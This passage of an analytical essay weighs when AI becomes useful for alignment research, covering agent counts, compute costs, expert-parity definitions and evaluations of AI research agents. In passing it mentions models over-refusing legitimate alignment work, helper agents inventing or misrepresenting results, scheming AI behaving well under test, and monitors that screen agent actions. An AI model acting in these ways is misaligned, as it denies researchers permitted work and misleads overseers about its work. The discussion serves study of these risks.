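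The study of planted hidden aims would benefit from many variants, with different aims, training methods and ways of detecting them. Each variant needs its own trained model, so the team may run out of chips before it runs out of copies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that was ideal for copies, with one alignment problem, a numerical score and a forum for sharing findings. Nine parallel agents recovered 97% of the available gain, while two people recovered 23%.

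Extra copies help much less when each step depends on the last. They may also help little with conceptual problems, such as whether a safety case still holds for a much more capable model. A team that asks a thousand copies for an opinion has a thousand essays to judge. If the copies all agree, it may only be because they share an assumption.

Some kinds of conceptual work might scale better. Copies could look for counterexamples to an argument, and one good counterexample is enough to refute it. But failing to find one is only weak evidence that the argument is right, because the copies may be unable to think of a counterexample even if one exists.

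### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Raj reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work at any given time on its most-used internal platform. Davidson and Houlden's definition gives the same number for a company with 1,000 researchers, but their AIs match the average researcher on every task and think 30 times faster. Anthropic's agents still work under supervision. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

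The figure does show that Anthropic can run agents on this scale and give them work. People can watch only a small part of that work. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked roughly 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000.

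But the count doesn't measure how much an agent achieves, how often it repeats another's work or whether people would otherwise have done the task. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress allows a rough check. METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, rising 1.9 times on Anthropic's own benchmark index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On those figures, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. If software accounts for half of progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, software research must be going about 2.4 times as fast.

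The next table shows how much extra parallel labour that would take at their lowest, middle and highest exponents for extra copies. The last two columns assume a company with 1,000 human researchers, an illustrative number and not Anthropic's actual staff.

| Exponent | Labour needed | Equivalents added | Equivalents per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 380 times | 380,000 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 20 times | 19,000 | 0.6 |
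| 0.6 | 4.4 times | 3,400 | 0.1 |

So even when the pace of progress is known, an agent could be worth a tenth of a researcher or thirteen researchers. Thirteen is hard to believe, because staff told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant, which suggests that the agents make existing researchers faster instead of acting as new ones. With Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.5 for speed, staff working about six times as fast would explain the same progress. In informal polls on Slack, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR considers these answers very weak evidence. METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the gain.

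For alignment, the number of agents working on it matters more than the total of 30,000. In one sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and 12% of the part that AI drove. If agents were divided in line with the 12% figure, about 3,600 would be doing safety work. The true number could be higher, because safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power. Anthropic also counted computing power that served safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*.

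Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Counting the agents working on each separately would help, but safety tasks differ in how much they benefit from more agents. Three thousand agents could find many more jailbreaks than thirty agents could, but if they all assessed the same safety case, they might all accept the same faulty step.

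## What the work costs in computing power

The number of artificial researchers matters little unless somebody can pay to run them. Suppose a model could find hidden aims in other models as well as the best human expert, but each attempt cost ten million dollars. No alignment team would use it, so research would go no faster. At a thousand dollars an attempt, the same model would change how the team worked. This suggests that a model's usefulness depends on the budget for running it, and that a usefulness threshold should include a price.

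### The price of a researcher-year

A full-time researcher works about 2,000 hours a year, or 7.2 million seconds. If an AI needs 100 tokens to match one second of a researcher's work, the guess behind the early estimate of 200,000 AI researchers, a year's work takes 720 million tokens. At $10 per million tokens, a round price for illustration, that costs $7,200. In general,

cost of a researcher-year in dollars = 7.2 × k × p

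where k is the number of tokens per second of human work and p is the price of a million tokens.

Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, which comes to $300,000 for 2,000 hours. At $10 per million tokens, AI is cheaper than that if k is below about 4,200. The guess of 100 could therefore be forty times too low and AI would still cost less. If k were 10,000, a researcher-year of AI work would cost $720,000, and hiring people would be cheaper.

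In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with automated alignment researchers, nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). At that rate, 2,000 hours would cost $45,000, about six times the simple estimate.

The agents did not save money compared with people. Two researchers spent seven days on the same problem. At $150 an hour and eight hours a day, their time would have cost $16,800, before computing. The agents were better value because they recovered far more of the available gain, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the problem as unusually well suited to automation.

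### Why the bill was six times higher

Part of the gap may come from rereading. A language model normally has to process the record of its session again before each new step, and providers charge for that too. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record. The final record is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 20 million tokens in total. If writing costs $10 per million tokens and rereading costs 50 cents per million, the session costs $2 for writing and about $10 for rereading.

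Shorter sessions reduce this cost. If the same agent starts afresh every 50 steps, rereading costs only about $2.50, plus the cost of any notes it carries over. In Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study, each attempt began a new session, and the agent kept a file of what it had tried and how it had scored. Running the agents (inference) cost roughly $4 an hour each, close to the $3.60 that the simple estimate implies.

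Failed attempts also use computing power. In the August study, the winning method for each alignment failure was the best of roughly 150 that the agents had trained and scored. In April, one of the most successful methods needed 16 training runs for a single result, because it combined 16 separately trained copies of a model. Wen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the amount of waste depends on how people organise the agents. Agents with a fixed workflow rushed into full training runs, while agents left to plan for themselves first tried experiments that needed less computing power.

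The April total included training the models that the agents experimented on, while the August figure of $4 covers only inference. The drop from $22.50 to $4 therefore does not show that prices fell fivefold in four months. Anthropic did not say how much of the April total went to running the agents and how much to running their experiments, so it is unclear how much a lower token price would reduce it.

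### Cheaper tokens and dearer tasks

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of a fixed level of ability falls quickly, while runs of the most capable models have become more expensive. Both can happen because a developer can offer last year's ability with a smaller model, while the newest models work on a problem for longer and use many more tokens.

Researchers disagree about the price of a completed task, which matters more to an alignment team than the price of a token. It depends on three things:

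price per completed task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ success rate

If tokens become five times cheaper but a newer agent uses ten times as many, each attempt costs twice as much. If the newer agent also succeeds 80% of the time instead of 20%, each completed task costs half as much. Falling token prices alone therefore don't determine whether completed tasks become cheaper.

The formula also leaves out the cost of people's time. Suppose an attempt costs $45 and a researcher needs an hour, at $150, to check it. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a usable result costs $1,950. A person who could do the task in ten hours at the same rate would cost $1,500. Even if the tokens were free, the AI's result would still cost $1,500, because the researcher would spend an average of ten hours checking attempts, nine of them on failures.

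The best objection to putting a budget into the definition is that prices are falling. If any given ability soon becomes cheap, its price only delays usefulness, and what matters is whether the model has the ability. This is largely right for tasks that today's models already do well, such as rerunning a published experiment. It is less convincing for the hardest alignment tasks, which may need the newest models, because those are becoming more expensive to run. The objection also applies only to the price of tokens. Epoch AI notes that AI chips still cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand for them continues to exceed supply.

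### Running the agents and running their experiments

Research by AI uses inference compute to run the agents and experiment compute to run the training and tests they launch. Cheaper tokens reduce only the cost of inference.

The August study shows how much the balance can vary. Each method got about 30 minutes on one H200, a powerful AI chip. If the five agents working on a failure ran for their full 48 hours, they completed one method every 1.6 agent-hours. At that rate, a researcher-year of 2,000 hours would produce 1,250 methods and use 625 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,900 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. This estimate leaves out the cost of scoring the trained models.

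The models in that study were small. One of the smallest had about 2 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Suppose the agents ran the same experiments on a model with 72 billion, and the cost grew in proportion to size:

| Work in 2,000 agent-hours | Inference | Experiments | Saving if tokens were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, with no experiments | $8,000 | $0 | 100% |
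| Half-hour runs on a 2-billion-parameter model | $8,000 | $1,900 | 81% |
| The same runs on a 72-billion-parameter model | $8,000 | $67,500 | 11% |

Research on the largest model would cost almost as much even if the agents' tokens were free. As in Amdahl's law, once agents are cheap, experiments account for most of the bill and limit how much research a budget can buy.

Alignment teams can't always avoid experiments that use a lot of computing power, because finding out whether a result from smaller experiments holds for a large model requires testing it on one. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, they found no clear improvement. They suspected that they had applied the idea badly, but also noted that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data.

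Experiments limit the speed of research as well as adding to its cost. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. A thousand agents would use up the April experiment's 800 agent-hours in 48 minutes. But a single training run in that experiment could take almost two hours, so the agents would have run out of time before seeing their first results or learning from each other's.

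Anthropic describes the same limit in *When AI builds itself*. The work now takes almost no human time but still requires compute, and progress depends largely on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly it gets the results. If AI systems eventually build their successors entirely by themselves, Anthropic expects the availability of compute, or the discovery of more efficient methods, to determine the speed of progress.

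METR found that no bottleneck was about to stop Anthropic's acceleration, which seems to point the other way. One explanation is that Anthropic kept buying chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that when researchers get faster, a company has a strong incentive to expand its experiments in proportion. In Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli uses, making labour four times faster makes research about 2.1 times faster and each additional chip about 2.1 times as valuable. If compute also grows fourfold, research goes four times faster.

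After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's estimate of about 80%. His estimate is subject to the same uncertainty as METR's, and it assumes that Anthropic expanded its compute in this way. If he is right, an alignment team that gets better agents without more chips should expect a smaller gain than Anthropic as a whole.

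### Theory needs readers more than chips

Conceptual research avoids most of these costs. An agent that looks for holes in a safety case trains no models, so its only computing cost is inference. At $7,200 or $8,000 per researcher-year, even a small charity could afford several of them.

The main expense is having people read what the AIs write. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so 720 million tokens are about 540 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 36,000 hours, or 18 working years, to read them. Most of those words would be rough working that nobody needs to see, but reading even 1% of them would take 360 hours. At $150 an hour, that would cost $54,000, more than seven times the price of the tokens.

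Compute-heavy work often takes people less time to check, because they can rely on a score for much of the checking. An agent that trains a model to be less sycophantic may use a lot of chips, but a researcher can see in a minute whether the benchmark score improved. A budget for automated alignment research therefore has to specify people's hours as well as computing power. With the same model, a team that has plenty of chips but few experienced reviewers could pass a threshold for empirical work and fail it for conceptual work.

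### How much compute safety gets

Anthropic reported that safety work used 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, and 12% of the research compute that AI drove. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) explains that this safety work covers alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations.

Safety research used 12% of AI-driven compute and 6% of all research compute, so safety compute was about twice as likely as the rest to be AI-driven. For example, if AI drove a quarter of all research compute, AI-driven safety work would be 3% of the total, or half of safety's 6%. AI-driven work on everything else would be 22% of the total, or less than a quarter of the other 94%. The ratio is about two whatever fraction AI drove.

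A company's largest training runs use enormous amounts of compute and may not count as AI-driven, which would lower AI's share of the capabilities total even if AI were as useful for capabilities as for safety. The percentages also cover only one week, and a single large run could shift them.

Anthropic calls its figures conservative, according to Business Today, and warns that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research relies more on human expertise. A theorist who solved an alignment problem on paper would add nothing to the 6%. A small share could also mean that safety teams lack the chips to test their ideas. The percentage alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart, but a count of the experiments that safety researchers proposed and could not run would help.

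It is also unclear which work counts as safety research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose rules for classifying compute use, intended for limits on how fast companies improve their models. They would rather label harmless work as capabilities than let a company disguise capabilities work as something else, and they treat activities that use little compute as negligible. These choices make sense for slowing AI down, but a measure of alignment effort that ignored low-compute activities would miss most conceptual research.

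Greenblatt's formula can be used to estimate roughly what a larger share of computing power would do for safety research. If safety's share doubled from 6% to 12% and its labour stayed the same, safety research would go 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times faster. Other research would lose 6 of its 94 percentage points and slow by about 3%. Greenblatt chose the exponents for capabilities research, so the gain for safety could be larger or smaller, but moving a little computing power from a large share to a small one slows the first much less than it speeds up the second.

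Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they divide their compute and independent auditors to verify the figures. In their invented example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 4% for other research, including safety. In a second version, capabilities research falls to 19% and other research rises to 11%, but most of the freed compute goes to serving customers. So restricting capabilities research would not by itself give most of it to alignment researchers. Anthropic expects its own figures to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down.

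### One model, two budgets

Suppose a second team, outside the AI companies, has the same staff and model as the ten-person example team and has $200,000 a year for compute. Both teams say AI will be useful enough when it supplies ten researcher-years of work a year. For simplicity, assume an agent-hour is worth as much as a researcher's hour.

Ten agent-years of theory work cost $80,000, at $8,000 each, and the outside team passes the threshold. Ten agent-years of experiments on small models cost about $99,000, and it passes again. Ten agent-years would cost $450,000 at the April experiment's price and about $755,000 on the 72-billion-parameter model, so the outside team fails both times by a wide margin. The team inside a company could pass in all four cases if the company gave it enough chips.

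The 3,600 or so agents that might be doing safety work at Anthropic would cost between $14,400 and $81,000 an hour, at $4 to $22.50 each. The outside team's annual budget would pay for about two and a half to fourteen hours of that work. An AI company doesn't pay the public price for its own model, but it gives up the chance to sell the same computing power to customers.

Outside groups have some advantages too. Anthropic has published the software that organises its automated researchers, and the April and August studies ran their main experiments on small models that anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. An outside group with enough money could also rent some of the rest.

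A forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz points out that companies have internal models more capable than the ones they sell. Outsiders cannot rent those models at any price.

Chan and colleagues propose tracking the capital share of spending on AI research, the part that goes to things like chips rather than wages. The example team's wages come to $3 million a year at $150 an hour. If it spent $80,000 on agents doing theory, its capital share would be under 3%. If it instead spent $755,000 on large-model experiments, the share would be 20%. A team could publish its capital share alongside any claim that AI had become useful to it, so that other teams could judge whether they could afford the same help.

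## Parity with top human experts

The expert-parity definition sets the threshold by the quality of AI research, rather than by how much of it a team's budget can buy. Under this definition, AI is useful enough once it does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

### From a minimal product to the best expert

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that researchers need not solve the whole alignment problem themselves, which might be beyond human ability. He suggested they instead build a "minimal viable product" (MVP), a business term for the simplest version of a product that is worth using. For Leike this meant an AI system aligned well enough to speed up aligning more capable systems.

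Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best experts, since it could work faster and try more things at once. Leike also found it easier to judge ideas than to have them, so people might get a hundred ideas from an AI and keep the best one. At the time, he had more promising projects than people to pursue them. With automation, an organisation could get more alignment research done by buying more computing power.

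A year later Leike's employer adopted a similar goal. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. The team planned to test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the methods could detect them.

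OpenAI did not specify which humans "human-level" referred to. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview about OpenAI's plan, describes the intended system as a "trustworthy" human-level researcher, which adds a condition unrelated to ability. OpenAI's 2028 target is for AI research in general.

In 2025, Carlsmith adopted Leike's term "alignment MVP" but defined it more strictly, as AI that safely does all the mental work of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. A tool that only doubled a good team's speed might meet Leike's definition but would fall well short of Carlsmith's.

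### Why aim at the best experts

Carlsmith worries that a few slow human researchers cannot keep up with the capabilities loop. He adds that learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work.

Carlsmith then compares two paths. On the humans-only path, people work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves. On the MVP path, they first build AI that safely matches the top experts, then use it to do the rest. He argues that building this AI can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could do the same research. So if people could complete the humans-only path, they could also complete the MVP path. But they might be able to build the expert-level AI even if they couldn't align a superintelligence without its help.

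This shows that the MVP path is at least as feasible, but whether it is faster depends on how much of the alignment problem people must solve to get there. Suppose people alone would need one unit of time for the whole problem. They spend a share m of it on building the expert-level AI, which then does the rest s times faster. The total time is

m + (1 − m)/s

This is Amdahl's law again, with m as the part that AI does not speed up. If s is 30, the MVP path compares with the humans-only path as follows:

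| Share of the problem people must solve first | Time needed, compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 90% | 90% |

In the last row, nearly all the difficulty lies in safely automating expert-level research. Carlsmith accepts that someone could believe this, but he doubts it because he expects superintelligence to bring problems of its own. He told a reader who asked for examples that superintelligences seem more likely to scheme, better able to corrupt the evidence from tests and harder for people to supervise. These are reasons to think m is well below 100%, but nobody has measured it.

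He also accepts that building a helper first isn't always efficient. Developing an AI just to fold your laundry would be silly, for example. Building a helper makes sense when the task is hard to do alone, the helper would make a big difference, and building it is much easier than finishing the task.

The argument is weaker if the AI only just reaches parity. Carlsmith notes that an AI only as good as top experts would add speed but no deeper understanding. If alignment is too hard for any amount of top-expert research to solve, parity will not be enough. In that case, he thinks the options are to never build superintelligence or to enhance human researchers, for example by emulating human brains on computers. Automated research could still help by producing evidence that alignment is that hard.

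But Carlsmith compares expert-level AI only with the harder goal of aligning a superintelligence directly, not with weaker AI that might be available sooner. His argument is a good reason to aim for expert parity, but it does not show that AI becomes useful only at that level.

### What "automation" means if people still check the work

The reader who asked Carlsmith for examples also argued that alignment research isn't really automated if people remain a required part of the process. Carlsmith's argument seems to require that a developer can quickly turn a lot of computing power into a lot of alignment research, and the reader argued that needing people would prevent this.

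The reader also saw a contradiction between Carlsmith's milestone, which requires an AI that can do all the mental work of alignment research, and his suggestion elsewhere that AIs could be safer if they did limited tasks with short-term aims. That mental work includes making sure that the pieces add up to a coherent plan. The reader worried about an unintentional "shell game" over which alignment work comes before the milestone and which comes after it.

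Carlsmith replied that people can stay involved without slowing the research by reviewing results as the AI produces them and stepping in only when they find a problem. He treats full deference as a separate decision. He said that anyone worried about a shell game can assume his milestone means AI ready for full deference, which would change little in his analysis. He also thinks that judging a long-term plan doesn't require long-term aims, because someone could judge one in five minutes in exchange for a piece of candy.

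His reply is convincing if reviewers can keep up or if mistakes found late are easy to fix. Suppose an AI finishes one project a day, but the ten-person example team can only review one a week. After eleven weeks the AI has finished 77 projects, and the team has reviewed 11. If the eleventh contains a serious mistake, up to 66 later projects may depend on it. If those projects are attempts to reduce sycophancy, the AI could redo them in about two months. But if the mistake was in a safety case, the developer may already have released the model.

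The team could avoid this by approving each project before starting the next, but then it would complete only one project a week, however fast the AI was. So matching the best experts determines how good each project is, but the speed of research also depends on how much unreviewed work a developer is willing to build on.

### Parity with whom?

People who say that AI has reached "human level" at research may have quite different humans in mind. The AI Futures Project, for example, defines several milestones beyond its Automated Coder. The table lists the group's milestones alongside the other standards that developers and researchers use:

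| Level | Kind of work | What the AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level researcher | A junior research job | Replace a junior employee |
| Average researcher | AI research | Match a company's average researcher |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI research | Match the best human's research taste and make human researchers unnecessary |
| Alignment MVP | Alignment research | Safely match or beat the top experts |
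| Superintelligent AI Researcher | AI research | Be twice as far above a company's best researcher as the best is above the median |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Virtually all mental work | Match or beat the top experts in every field |

Davidson and Houlden define full automation relative to the average researcher. Carlsmith's milestone, the alignment MVP, is the only one of the two that is specific to alignment. An AI could match the best human at choosing experiments that make models more capable, where it can learn from benchmark scores, and still be worse than a good alignment researcher at judging a safety case.

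Carlsmith expects AI to become capable of top-level alignment research in time, because he thinks any AI capable of escaping human control could also do that research. One reason is that a rogue AI would probably need to solve the alignment problem for itself. But developers may be unable to get the AI to do research at that level. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts to give feedback. AI also tends to do much better on tasks that developers have specifically worked to improve.

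It is also unclear who should decide which experts are the best. Carlsmith cites a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky that people spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher. If observers cannot agree on which of two leading experts is right, they may not agree on whether an AI matches either one. Carlsmith notes that the question arises in principle in every science, because some people reject evolution or think the earth is flat. He also finds that analytic philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree on the answers. So graders might agree that an AI had found a strong objection to a safety case without agreeing on whether the system was safe.

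### The entry-level test

Anthropic's earlier safety policy used the entry-level standard. In a February 2026 risk report, the company argued that the risk from automated research and development was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. One question was whether the model could become a "drop-in L4", a replacement for a junior employee, within three months with modest improvements to its tools.

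Staff reported a median twofold productivity gain from Opus 4.6. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), a newsletter that quotes the model's system card, gives a range of 30% to 700% for individual estimates, meaning that staff believed the model made them between 1.3 and eight times as productive. People who disagree this much about how useful a model is to them may also disagree about what it would take to replace a junior colleague.

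METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small (16 people) and the questions were poorly framed and not fine-grained enough. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The conclusion may still have been correct, but if one in ten employees had seen the model do everything a junior researcher does, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

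Replacing a junior employee requires an AI to do every part of the job, including parts that a more senior person might do badly, so it also isn't a small step on the way to matching an expert. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, but it shows that a model can far outdo experts on one task without being able to do a junior employee's whole job.

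### Testing whole research projects

A fairer test of parity would give AI the same research question as human experts and let people who understand it judge the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran such a test, which they call a shadow evaluation, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference.

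The first question, from the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike the data it was designed for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own computing, and additional credit for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the other 1 out of 6 (strong reject). They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the conclusions and the writing. One author was particularly struck that an agent concluded no useful signal existed after a few had failed.

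The agents' initial ideas were reasonable and resembled the ones the authors had started with, but the agents gave up on them too quickly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When reviews by other AIs found fundamental problems, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Neither agent started over with a new approach, and each left more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

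Before the test, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix, which did not happen. The collaborators underestimated the agents' engineering, but most correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid.

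Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had spent months on their own answers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, which could have affected the design or interpretation of the test. The team repeated the experiment on tables with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's agent software, and found similar failures. Unlike the earlier agent, which had relied mostly on artificial changes, this one used a real dataset, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

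The test also had no human control group. The original authors spent months on their papers, and a good researcher with only six days might have had a paper rejected too. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents didn't use all the time they had and the reviewers objected mainly to the agents' judgement. That is plausible, but comparing the agents with people who had the same six days would test parity more directly. Developers have released stronger models since the test.

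The AI reviewers may be the most interesting part of the result for alignment, because they identified many of the same faults as the human experts. If AI can recognise bad research before it can produce good research, developers could use its reviews to train AI to do better research, as Leike hoped when he said judging ideas was easier than having them. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or rejected everything.

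### Testing the next step

Anthropic tested a smaller part of research, the choice of what to do next. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher went down an unproductive path before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposed next step was better than the researcher's.

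Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, five months later, beat it 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better, because it wanted realistic situations where the right step wasn't obvious and the human choice could be a fixed baseline for comparing successive models. The result therefore does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

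To check for bias in the judge, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The two results together give a rough idea of how often AI would win overall. If researchers take an unproductive path at a share x of the moments when they choose a next step, the model wins

0.64x + 0.20(1 − x)

of the time. For the model to win half of all comparisons, x would have to be about 68%. If researchers go wrong at one moment in ten, the model wins about 24% of the time. This assumes that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview and that the two samples represent good and bad moments in general, and neither assumption is certain.

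Even so, a model that usually has worse ideas than a researcher can be a valuable second opinion if the researcher can recognise when its idea is better. If the example team asked for a suggestion before each major experiment and could tell good advice from bad, it would avoid some mistakes and lose only the time spent reading the suggestions.

Anthropic sees day-to-day research as largely a chain of such choices, so it considers the test a relevant measure of whether AI could eventually run an investigation alone. Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that good individual steps may not be enough. Their agents ran sensible follow-up experiments but did not notice that the project as a whole needed a new direction. Anthropic's test would not detect this failure, because each model made only one choice and did not continue the research from there.

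### Sufficient, unnecessary and possibly late

If an AI safely did all the mental work of alignment research as well as the top experts, it would be useful enough for almost any purpose. A developer could still fail to benefit by giving it too little compute or time.

But AI can speed up research without reaching parity, since the example team could work four times as fast with an AI that never had a research idea. Carlsmith also calls automating empirical alignment research alone "a huge win" and gives examples of how it could help with conceptual work. AIs that were good only at experiments might plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who overlook them, and measure whether an AI assistant helps those people spot the mistakes. They could also keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and test whether physicists from other fields could use the AI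 to rediscover them.

Parity may also come too late, a risk Leike acknowledged in his original proposal. Most of the time spent on empirical alignment research goes into work similar to other machine-learning research, so by the time AI contributes significantly to alignment, it may already be automating the research that makes AI more capable. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum post that links to Leike's proposal, identified this as one of the main points of disagreement, asking whether, before the MVP had done much work, people would build systems that need new conceptual ideas to be safe.

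In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the time between AI that matches the best human AI researchers and superintelligence varies enormously. It can be months, or progress can stall until developers get more compute. If expert-level alignment research arrived at the same time as expert-level AI research, there might be only months to do the alignment work. Leike thought that work on an MVP might not change the overall rate of AI progress, because model capabilities would probably determine when AI automated machine-learning research anyway.

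Carlsmith doesn't recommend waiting for parity. He thinks when it arrives depends partly on the data and effort developers put in beforehand. If the example team adopted AI only once it matched the best experts, the team would miss years of faster coding and experiments and have less experience of how the AI fails.

Expert parity is more useful for deciding when people can safely check AI's work less often, since mistakes matter more when nobody else catches them. But that decision also depends on whether the AI works safely, as Carlsmith's definition requires, and safety is harder to test than research skill. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their agents' logs, and the main agents caught all five cases in which their helper agents invented or misrepresented results. But those agents had little reason to hide anything, and a scheming AI might behave just as well in a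 six-day test.

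## Whether coding gains carry over to alignment research

Most of the evidence that AI speeds up research comes from coding, and it applies to alignment only if the gains carry over. The usual argument that they do has three premises: much alignment work is machine-learning engineering, AI speeds up engineering, and researchers will spend the time they save on alignment ideas. If all three are true, a developer could use coding speed, which is much easier to measure, as a rough usefulness threshold for alignment.

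### How much of the work is engineering

Much of alignment research is engineering. The essay *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* finds it plausible that many of the tasks are typical of software and machine-learning work, such as debugging complex code. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect*, gives examples of tasks that a researcher can specify completely, including running standard tests on a new model and implementing a written AI debate procedure in code. In March 2026, he expected AI to take over nearly all such work, for most alignment purposes, within six to twelve months.

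But the activity that takes most of a team's time may not be what limits its progress. Africa thinks the main bottleneck is turning a vague worry into a question precise enough to study. Before anyone can test for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to hide other aims, somebody has to define it precisely enough that a test would measure the right thing. In three of the five research agendas he reviewed, researchers had not yet found the right questions. AI can suggest many definitions, but people still have to recognise the good one. He guesses that this kind of help might roughly double the speed of such work and expects no larger speedup before about September 2027. He calls the quantitative evidence on this point thin, and developers have released much stronger models since he wrote.

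The essay on alignment as a science uses a distinction from engineering to support a similar conclusion. Verification means checking whether engineers built a system correctly, and validation means checking whether they built the right system. Testing whether a model meets a written specification is verification. Deciding whether the specification describes what people need from an aligned model is validation, and the essay expresses doubt that a partly aligned AI could help much with it.

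### Alignment engineering has its own difficulties

AI speeds up engineering, though estimates of how much vary widely. But alignment code sometimes has to meet requirements that ordinary code does not. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py. The code runs correctly, but the model under test can read the file name and learn what the researchers are looking for. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake.

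Models may also refuse the work. Africa mentions internal evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute that Claude refuses too many requests for alignment research, but gives no numbers. One likely reason is that researchers often have to ask for things that look harmful out of context, such as a prompt that tempts a model to lie.

Bugs are also harder to notice in alignment research. If a change meant to speed up training has a bug, training usually gets slower or fails. If a test for deception has a bug, it may find no deception, which is the result researchers hoped for. A critic in the discussion under Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* avoids language models for mathematics and unusual algorithms because their output looks right even when it is wrong. Finding and fixing the mistakes seems to take the critic longer than doing the work from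 scratch.

### Where the saved time goes

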